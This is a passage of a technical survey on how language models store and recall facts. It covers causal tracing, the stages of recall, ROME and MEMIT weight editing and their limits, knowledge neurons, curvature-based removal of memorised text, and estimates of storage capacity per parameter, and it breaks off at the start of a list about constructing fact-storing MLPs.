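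Looking at neurons one by one does not show which parts of the model matter for a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, addressed this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the subject and then looks for activations that repair the answer. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers record every activation and the probability of "German".
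2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", at three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. The model loses much of its information about whom the prompt concerns.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one vector from the clean run, at one position and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The total effect is the drop in the answer's probability from the first run to the second. The indirect effect of a vector is the rise in that probability from the second run to the third. For example, if the three probabilities were 0.40, 0.10 and 0.25, the total effect would be 0.30 and the vector's indirect effect would be 0.15, or half of the total.

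Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject recovered at most 8.7 of those points, at layer 15. Restoring a vector at the last position of the prompt also had a strong effect, but only in the last layers, where the answer has to be present anyway.

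They then restored only what the MLP layers or the attention layers had added at the subject's last token. Restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. Next, they restored the stream but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Restoring clean vectors in the lowest layers therefore helps only if the middle MLP layers can process them.

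From this they hypothesised that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, that their outputs add up, and that attention copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, and tried to confirm this by rewriting a fact in the weights of a single layer.

Causal tracing can point to a region of the model but not to a single layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which follows the same procedure, notes that one MLP layer contributes so little that restoring it alone barely helps, so researchers restore a block of neighbouring layers together.

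The region seems fairly general. The same paper found it in four diffusion language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) found strong effects at the subject's last token in Mamba, an architecture without attention heads. That experiment replaced the subject with another one (Michael Jordan with Pelé) instead of adding noise, so the finding does not depend on noise.

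It is less clear which components matter most there. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts per model and confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. But holding those outputs at their corrupted values hardly reduced the recovery, which is hard to explain if they play a central role. Choe and colleagues think this second test suppresses attention too weakly. When they set five layers' outputs to zero at once, attention again had the larger effect. Because the two unusual models are closely related, they are better counted as a single exception.

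### Three stages of recall

Causal tracing locates useful information but does not follow its movement. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed it by blocking attention between chosen positions. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the shares zero, in every head of several neighbouring layers. On about 1,200 correctly answered prompts each for GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they found three stages:

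1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the stream at its last token.
2. **Relation.** The last position collects information about the relation. Blocking its attention to the tokens outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%.
3. **Extraction.** In higher layers, the last position attends to the subject and takes out the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking this attention lowered the probability by up to 60%.

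Researchers found evidence for enrichment by converting the stream at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the higher layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers cancelled the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers, but by less than 30% when they did the same to attention layers. The measure is generous because any uncommon word in those paragraphs counts as an attribute.

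Extraction was tested by checking what each attention layer added at the last position. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's addition had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own stream at that point, so the heads do more than pass along whatever is most prominent there.

Some of the information that attention heads add comes from their own weights. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's OV circuit, written as a table from input tokens to output tokens, had the attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. Attention heads therefore store some facts about a subject, as MLP layers do, and Meng and colleagues' description of attention as a copying step is too simple.

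In the Merkel prompt, "mother tongue" comes before the name, so the stream at "Merkel" can already contain information about the relation. Early layers could in principle look up little besides her language. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, so the model has to process it without information about the relation. Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject did, whichever came first in the prompt.

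In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) provide some evidence for the second stage in newer models. They trained probes on what each head adds just before the answer, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With five examples per relation, the probes told five relations apart about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes received only the part of each head's output that came from the subject's last token. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from other tokens, although a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

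### Several weak contributions

For nearly a third of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the answer did not rank first in any attention layer's output. This may be because no single part needs to identify the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in *Summing Up The Facts* (2024) that models add up several contributions, most of which would not be enough alone.

Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, they could divide its direct effect on the logits into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. In Pythia 2.8B, they found four kinds of contribution, illustrated here with invented numbers for the Merkel prompt:

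| Contribution to the logit of | German | French | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers at the last position | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The subject heads give equal scores to "German" and "Berlin", and the relation heads give equal scores to "German" and "French". Adding the two sets of scores gives "German" 88% of the probability if these three words are the only candidates.

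Chughtai and colleagues classed a head as a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens, and as a relation head if the ratio was reversed. Subject heads contribute even when the attribute they supply is irrelevant. For example, one still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the scores of many countries or many sports, almost regardless of the subject. Patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average, which supports the claim that they carry no information about the subject.

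This explains why related wrong answers also rank high in the model's output. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that several shallow computations are easier to learn than one deep one, and that small errors in each do little harm because softmax magnifies the lead of the answer they agree on. They tested a small set of handwritten prompts, mostly on one model, and counted the model as correct if the answer was among its top ten tokens.

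The same mechanism may partly explain the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" tend not to learn "B is A". Training on "A is B" strengthens a route from A's representation to B's logit, but this mechanism would not create one from B's representation to A's logit. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

### The layers that one fact needs

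Averages over a thousand facts can hide how the model retrieves any one of them. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) therefore searches for the layers each fact needs, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The search uses two operations, both applied only at the positions of the subject.

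Locking finds the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the subject. The researchers take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and feed them, unchanged, to every later layer. All other positions run normally and can still attend to the subject. The researchers call the attribute "ready" at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" with these vectors locked.

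Isolating is a way to test which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", to which the model outputs "English". To test a path through layers 4 and 8, the researchers feed the original embedding of "Angela Merkel" into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 into layer 8. All the other layers before layer 8 receive the vectors from the Gates run. If the model still outputs "German", those other layers did not need to process anything about Merkel.

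The search starts from the embedding and takes the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeats this from the layer it has reached. In the researchers' illustration, jumping to layer 5 changes the answer from "German" to "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves it, so the search goes to layer 4 and then jumps to layer 8.

| Average over 2,000 prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
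| Layer by which the attribute is ready | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

(Path lengths count the embedding as a layer. The numbering of the actual layers starts at zero, which is why a path can be longer than the number of its last layer.)

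The early finish fits the three-stage account, in which enrichment happens in the lower layers. But the usual path has several layers, all necessary, which is evidence against the idea that one layer looks up the whole fact. The evidence that recall skips layers is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama, where two-thirds of the paths use every layer up to the one where they end.

The stages also overlap more than the three-stage account suggests. If the model completed the subject's vector before reading it, the finished vector should be enough to recall the fact. But when Hochman and colleagues gave the finished vector to all later layers and the Gates vectors to all earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In about half of the Llama paths and 64% of the Qwen paths, at least one layer also had to pass information about the subject to later positions. Those positions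 had therefore begun to use the subject before the model had finished processing it.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store a fact across several layers, and their experiments are consistent with this but do not prove it. A layer that stores nothing about Merkel's language can still be necessary because it joins "Angela" to "Merkel". The locked vector may also identify Merkel without containing "German", because later heads still run, and some of them have subject-attribute pairs in their own weights that could supply it. Each step in a path is a whole layer, with both attention and an MLP, so the paths cannot confirm or refute what Choe and colleagues found in Qwen.

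### Alternative paths

To look for alternatives, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end where the attribute is normally ready. For about four in five facts, they found a different path that also worked, usually longer and ending much deeper in the model. For about a third of the facts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also produced the right answer.

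This redundancy resembles the backup heads that take over when researchers remove GPT-2's name movers. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that the need for several steps helps explain why the best layer for editing a fact often differs from the one causal tracing identifies.

The search always takes the longest jump available and looks for only one alternative per fact, so it probably misses many others. The layer where the alternatives end also depends partly on the method. When the researchers gave the skipped layers a held copy of the Merkel vector instead of the Gates vectors, the paths stayed about the same length, but the alternatives ended at layer 17.7 on average in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen.

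Hochman and colleagues also caution that they found the alternative paths by intervening on the model. The model may never use these paths for this purpose in an ordinary run, and the paths could be remnants of training.

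## Editing weights to test where knowledge is stored

If a fact is stored in a particular set of weights, changing those weights should change that fact and little else. Meng and colleagues used this idea to test their conclusion from causal tracing that middle MLP layers retrieve facts at the last token of the subject. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites one fact by changing one matrix in one of those layers.

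### A matrix as a memory

ROME edits $W$, the second matrix of an MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat the layer's neuron activations together as a key and the matrix's output as its value, so a fact can be spread over many neurons.

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ the values it should return. The derivation assumes that training has found the $W$ with the smallest squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

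$$WC = VK^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should keep this error as small as possible while returning a new value $v_*$ for one key $k_*$. A Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ (here a vector) enforces the requirement $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, and the derivative is now zero when

$$\hat{W}C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$ and leaves $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$, and then choosing $\Lambda$ so that the new key returns the new value, gives the update:

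$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Because $V$ has dropped out, the edit can be computed without knowing what else the matrix stores. Meng and colleagues only had to estimate $C$, which they did from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change to the matrix is "rank one", meaning that it is one column times one row. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, so the edit mostly affects inputs whose keys resemble $k_*$.

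To illustrate the update in two dimensions with invented numbers, suppose $W$ is the identity matrix and ordinary text contains the key (1, 0) four times for every (0, 1). Then $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $W$ maps the new key (1, 1) to (1, 1), and the edited matrix should map it to (1, 3).

The missing part of the value is (0, 2). $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25, so $\Lambda$ is (0, 1.6). The update leaves the first row of $W$ alone and adds (0.4, 1.6) to the second. The last column of this table shows a simpler edit that ignores $C$ and adds (1, 1) to the second row:

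| Key | Output before | After ROME | After the simpler edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the new key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 2) |

Both edits insert the new value, but ROME disturbs the common key less and the rare one more. Its total squared error is 3.2 (4 × 0.4² + 1.6²), compared with 5 for the simpler edit. With only two dimensions, some damage to the old keys is unavoidable. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid it.

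### Rewriting a fact about Pierre Curie

In one example, Meng and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie worked in medicine instead of physics. This takes three steps:

1. To get the key, run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Pierre Curie", and average the neuron activations at the last token.
2. To get the value, search for a vector that makes the model answer "medicine" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" close to the original ones.
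3. Put both into the update formula.

After the edit, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. It still wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy and astrophysics.

The main test used 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for this purpose. An edit succeeds on a prompt if it makes the new answer more probable than the old one. For similar subjects, the old answer should remain more probable.

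| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. When Meng and colleagues tried it at every layer and token, it worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this to confirm that those layers store the facts.

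### Many facts at once

ROME edits a single fact. MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, can insert about a hundred times as many facts as earlier methods. It spreads the change over several MLP layers. With the new keys as columns of $K_*$ and their target values as columns of $V_*$, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer as

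$$\Delta = (V_* - WK_*)\,K_*^{\top}\,(C + K_*K_*^{\top})^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, but ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows an approximate match. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT's formula returns about (1, 2.1) for the new key instead of (1, 3), but it disturbs each old key only a little more than half as much as ROME's does.

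### Realistic answers and repeated edits

The success rate of editing depends a good deal on how researchers test it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that models from 2023 and 2024 had answered wrongly. About 96% of edits succeeded under the usual tests, but when an edited Llama 2 7B had to write its own answers, the average success rate was 38.5%.

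The usual tests rely on teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct answer one token at a time. For example, if the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong name, the test still supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts what comes next. These tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they miss any later errors.

ROME and MEMIT scored above average on Llama 2, at 58.5% and 55.2%. Two newer methods that keep edits in added parameters, GRACE and WISE, fell to 1.2% and 21.6%, mainly because the models gave the right answer and then added false information. On CounterFact, ROME still succeeded 84% to 88% of the time under realistic testing. Single edits can therefore work quite well, although less reliably than the original scores suggest.

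Repeated editing is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues found that average success dropped to about 10% after only 1,000 edits to the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as edits accumulated in GPT-J, facts about similar subjects began to change and the model lost earlier edits, though ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT. The ROME formula suggests one reason. $C$ describes the keys in ordinary text, so the update doesn't specifically protect facts that earlier edits inserted.

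### Facts that should change too

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. For example, if a model is edited to say that Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College, it should also say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing methods got about 50% of these implied facts right, compared with 90% of simple paraphrases of the edited fact.

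Niu and colleagues added two tests, which check whether an edit carries over to synonyms and to reversed statements. They edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit, it named Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Across larger sets of facts, the ROME editing method changed the edited statement at least 96% of the time but did much worse on both tests.

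I find the synonym failures more telling than the reversed ones. Rome would still be the capital of Italy after the edit, and the reversal curse also affects facts learned in training. Meng and colleagues had warned that reversing a fact takes a separate edit. But "tooth pain" should lead to the same advice as "toothache". The update formula offers an explanation, because the edit affects "tooth pain" only if that phrase's key at the edited layer resembles the key for "toothache". ROME changes what the model retrieves for certain wordings of a subject, which is less than changing what it treats as true.

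### Knowledge neurons

A stronger claim about storage came from Dai and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that a fact sits in about two to five "knowledge neurons". Their method scores neuron $i$, whose activation on a prompt is $a_i$, by

$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\gamma$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that neuron's activation. The integral adds up the effect of raising the neuron from zero to its actual value. With everything else held fixed, it equals the drop in probability from switching that one neuron off.

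The method then keeps neurons that score highly on most prompts for the same fact. It adjusts the threshold until two to five remain, so the small number of neurons is partly a result of the search procedure.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". The search identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with a plural determiner. Switching this neuron off lowered the probability of words such as "several", as expected, but also of "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to appear before plural nouns. The neuron seems to reflect which words occur together more than it reflects the grammatical rule.

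Switching these neurons off also flipped few of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect determiner (at most 5.2%). For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP layers hold patterns of word use and that calling these patterns knowledge is a mistake.

This is partly a disagreement about the word "knowledge". Grammar can be localised to a few high-scoring neurons as well as facts can, so finding such neurons is not special to facts. This isn't evidence that facts are stored elsewhere, but the low success rates count heavily against the claim that those neurons hold a fact by themselves.

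### What a successful edit proves

Meng and colleagues had compared causal tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether the two also agree for individual facts. If tracing points to layer 17 for one fact and layer 5 for another, editing should work better at layer 17 for the first and layer 5 for the second.

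"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the correct answer when noise hid the subject, as it does in causal tracing. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

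Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layer 5 raises the logit of "Seattle" by 3 whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle, and layer 20 adds nothing about the city. An edit that makes layer 20 raise the logit of "Paris" by 6 puts "Paris" ahead by 3. The edit succeeds even though "Seattle" is still stored in layer 5 and layer 20 never held the fact. ROME is well suited to producing this kind of override because it searches directly for a value that makes the model give the desired answer.

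A successful edit shows that the input to the edited matrix distinguishes the subject from most others and that later layers can use the matrix's new output. The layer can therefore store a fact about the subject, which supports Meng and colleagues' conjecture that many middle layers could store any given fact. The edit does not show that the layer held the original fact, that the model needed that layer to recall it, or that no other layer would have worked as well. The alternative recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found are another reason to expect that edits can succeed in several places.

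### Removing the weights that few inputs use

Researchers can also remove a whole class of weights, instead of rewriting chosen facts, and see which abilities get worse. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) chose the class by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

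Earlier work had associated memorised examples with high curvature, because a small change to the weights can ruin an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues point out that the opposite holds when curvature is averaged over many texts. A direction that serves a single memorised passage then has lower curvature than one that serves a shared skill. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in 1,000 and zero for the others has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

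Computing the curvature for every pair of weights is impossible in a large model, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$, it needs only two smaller matrices: $A$, the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the inputs $x$, and $G$, the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the gradients $g$ of the loss at the output. ($A$ is built in the same way as ROME's $C$.) If $G$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $A$ has eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, then

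$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\; u_i v_j^{\top}$$

and the direction $u_i v_j^{\top}$ has a curvature of about $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The edit keeps the directions with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. For example, if both sets of eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the four products are 16, 4, 4 and 1. The largest makes up 64% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps only that direction.

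Merullo and colleagues applied this 60% threshold to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Completing historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
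| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Recitation almost disappeared, arithmetic and recall of facts got worse, and most non-numerical reasoning survived. The model's general predictions got somewhat worse, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

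The improvements in logic are less convincing. In the example Merullo and colleagues give, the edited model reached the right answer to a true/false expression by evaluating one part wrongly and then combining the parts in the wrong order.

Accuracy seemed to fall most for rare facts. It barely changed for common relations such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value for company CEOs. The frequency ranking is rough because it comes partly from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

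These results show that recitation depends on the deleted weights much more than reasoning does, but are weaker evidence that curvature is the best way to find such weights. Deleting the smallest singular values from matrices in a single layer, which requires no curvature estimate, reduced recitation to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations, with similar perplexity. Merullo and colleagues also chose which layers to edit by checking where recitation fell, and they expect further training could bring back some of the memorised text.

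The cause of the drop in arithmetic is still unknown. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few other inputs use. In either case, arithmetic would depend on directions with low average curvature, so deleting those directions would damage it.

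## How many facts weights can hold

ROME treats an MLP matrix as a memory that maps keys to values, which raises the question of how many pairs a matrix can hold before they interfere with one another. Researchers study this with randomly generated facts so that they know exactly what there was to store, since nobody has a list of the facts in a model trained on web text.

### A matrix that stores pairs

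The simplest memory of this kind is a linear associative memory, which adds up one term per fact:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}, \qquad W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

For a stored key of length 1, the second formula gives the right value plus interference from every other fact, in proportion to how much that fact's key overlaps with the stored one. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but only $d$ of them fit in $d$ dimensions. A little interference is harmless, because the right value only has to score higher (have a larger inner product with the output) than any other value.

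For example, with invented numbers, let France have the key (1, 0) and Japan (0, 1), and let Paris have the value (0, 1) and Tokyo (1, 0). The matrix recalls both capitals perfectly, each with a lead of 1. Now add Peru, with the key (0.6, 0.8), and Lima, with the value (0.8, −0.6):

| Key | Score for Paris | Score for Tokyo | Score for Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Japan | −0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
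| Peru | 0 | 1.60 | 1.28 |

The leads of the two old facts shrink to 0.16 and 0.04, and the matrix gets the new fact wrong. Peru's key overlaps heavily with Japan's, so the output for Peru contains a lot of Tokyo.

A different matrix can still store all three. For example, the matrix with rows (−2, 4) and (0, −1) gives Lima a score of 2.08 and Tokyo a score of 2 when the key is Peru, and it also gets the other two facts right. Adding up the facts therefore doesn't use all of a matrix's capacity.

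### The limit for one matrix

With random keys and values in many dimensions, most overlaps are small and partly cancel. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the right value scores about 1, while each wrong value gets a random score with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$, where $n$ is the number of facts and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The highest wrong score is then about $\sqrt{2n\log n}/d$ (with natural logarithms). In 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.43 for 10,000 facts, 0.92 for 40,000 and 1.52 for 100,000.

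Recall should fail when the highest wrong score reaches 1, i.e. when

$$d^2 = 2n \log n$$

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this is the exact limit for large $d$. Some matrix almost certainly recalls every fact above the limit, and almost certainly none does below it. They also proved that the plain sum works if $d^2$ exceeds $8n\log n$. To lower the 8 to 2, they used the sum for most of the dimensions and reserved a small block for correcting the facts it got wrong or nearly got wrong.

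For 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 when the keys are at right angles to each other. Since picking one of $n$ values takes $\log_2 n$ bits, a matrix that stores as many facts as the formula allows holds about 0.72 bits per weight.

A matrix can hold more facts if the right value only has to rank near the top. According to another of their formulas, it can hold about a quarter as many facts as it has weights, or some 246,000 in this case, and put the right value in the top tenth for almost all keys. This weaker recall could still be useful in a transformer, where several weak contributions often add up to the answer.

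### Why an MLP layer can hold more

The capacity of a single matrix depends on the width of the residual stream. Adding a second matrix after it doesn't help, because the product of the two is again a $d$-by-$d$ matrix. An MLP layer avoids this limit because of the nonlinear function between its matrices. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, chose the weights of an MLP so that its output is approximately

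$$F(k) \approx \sum_j v_j\, (k_j \cdot k)^p$$

A matching key still contributes its value at full strength, but the power $p$ shrinks partial overlaps. In the example, $p = 4$ reduces Peru's overlap with Japan from 0.8 to 0.41 and its overlap with France from 0.6 to 0.13. Lima then scores 1.25 and Tokyo 1.21, so all three facts are recalled correctly. Higher powers require more neurons to approximate.

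Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP with $m$ neurons can store $n$ facts if $md$ is at least $n$ times some power of $\log n$. Apart from the logarithms, capacity is therefore proportional to the number of weights, and a layer can gain capacity by adding neurons without increasing $d$, the width of the stream. When they trained MLPs on random associations, the number stored followed the same pattern.

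No other design can do much better. Choosing one of $V$ answers for each of $F$ facts takes $F \log_2 V$ bits, so if each weight can hold $b$ bits, the number of weights $P$ must satisfy

$$P \ge \frac{F \log_2 V}{b}$$

For a million facts with a million possible answers, this is about 20 million bits, or 10 million weights at 2 bits each.

Attention weights can hold facts too. Nichani and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and output the answer. They proved that it can reach perfect accuracy if it has either enough attention weights or enough MLP weights to hold the facts.

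### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people to measure the capacity of trained transformers. Each person had a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city where the person worked. Excluding the name, these details amount to 47.6 bits per person.

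They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on sentences that stated these details, and calculated what the models had learned from their losses on the names and details alone:

$$\text{bits learned} = N\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million), and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of details. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the total losses, in nats, on a name and on a person's details, and dividing them by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. With 10 million people, a perfect model would store about 4 bits per name and 47.6 bits of details per person, or 516 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them takes 258 million parameters.

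The best models at each size reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The result held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, almost regardless of their depth and width. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

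Models with no MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but they fell behind by a factor of more than 1.5 when each fact appeared 100 times. Attention layers can therefore store facts without MLP layers, but this doesn't show how a model with both divides the facts between them.

### 3.6 bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there was no pattern to learn. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. The amount memorised is the information in the dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode the dataset with the trained model's help.

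As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Morris and colleagues estimate 3.6 bits per parameter overall. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, so doubling the precision of the weights increased capacity by less than a tenth.

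The two experiments count different things, so this doesn't contradict the figure of 2 bits. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about its training sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and personal details, though their models also had to learn the sentences around them. After fine-tuning, their models could also use these facts to answer questions such as when a person was born, an ability that reciting a random sequence doesn't require.

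The amount of training also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps in batches of 2,048 sequences, so a model at the limit of its capacity saw each sequence more than 50,000 times. I read 3.6 as an estimate of raw storage and 2 as an estimate of how much of that storage a well-trained model can use for facts.

Neither number is a count of facts. A birth date in the biographies takes 16 bits and a gender takes one, so the same model could hold far more people's genders than birth dates.

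### Building the weights without training

A theorem that an MLP can hold many facts is more informative if it comes with the weights. The construction in Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, takes four steps:

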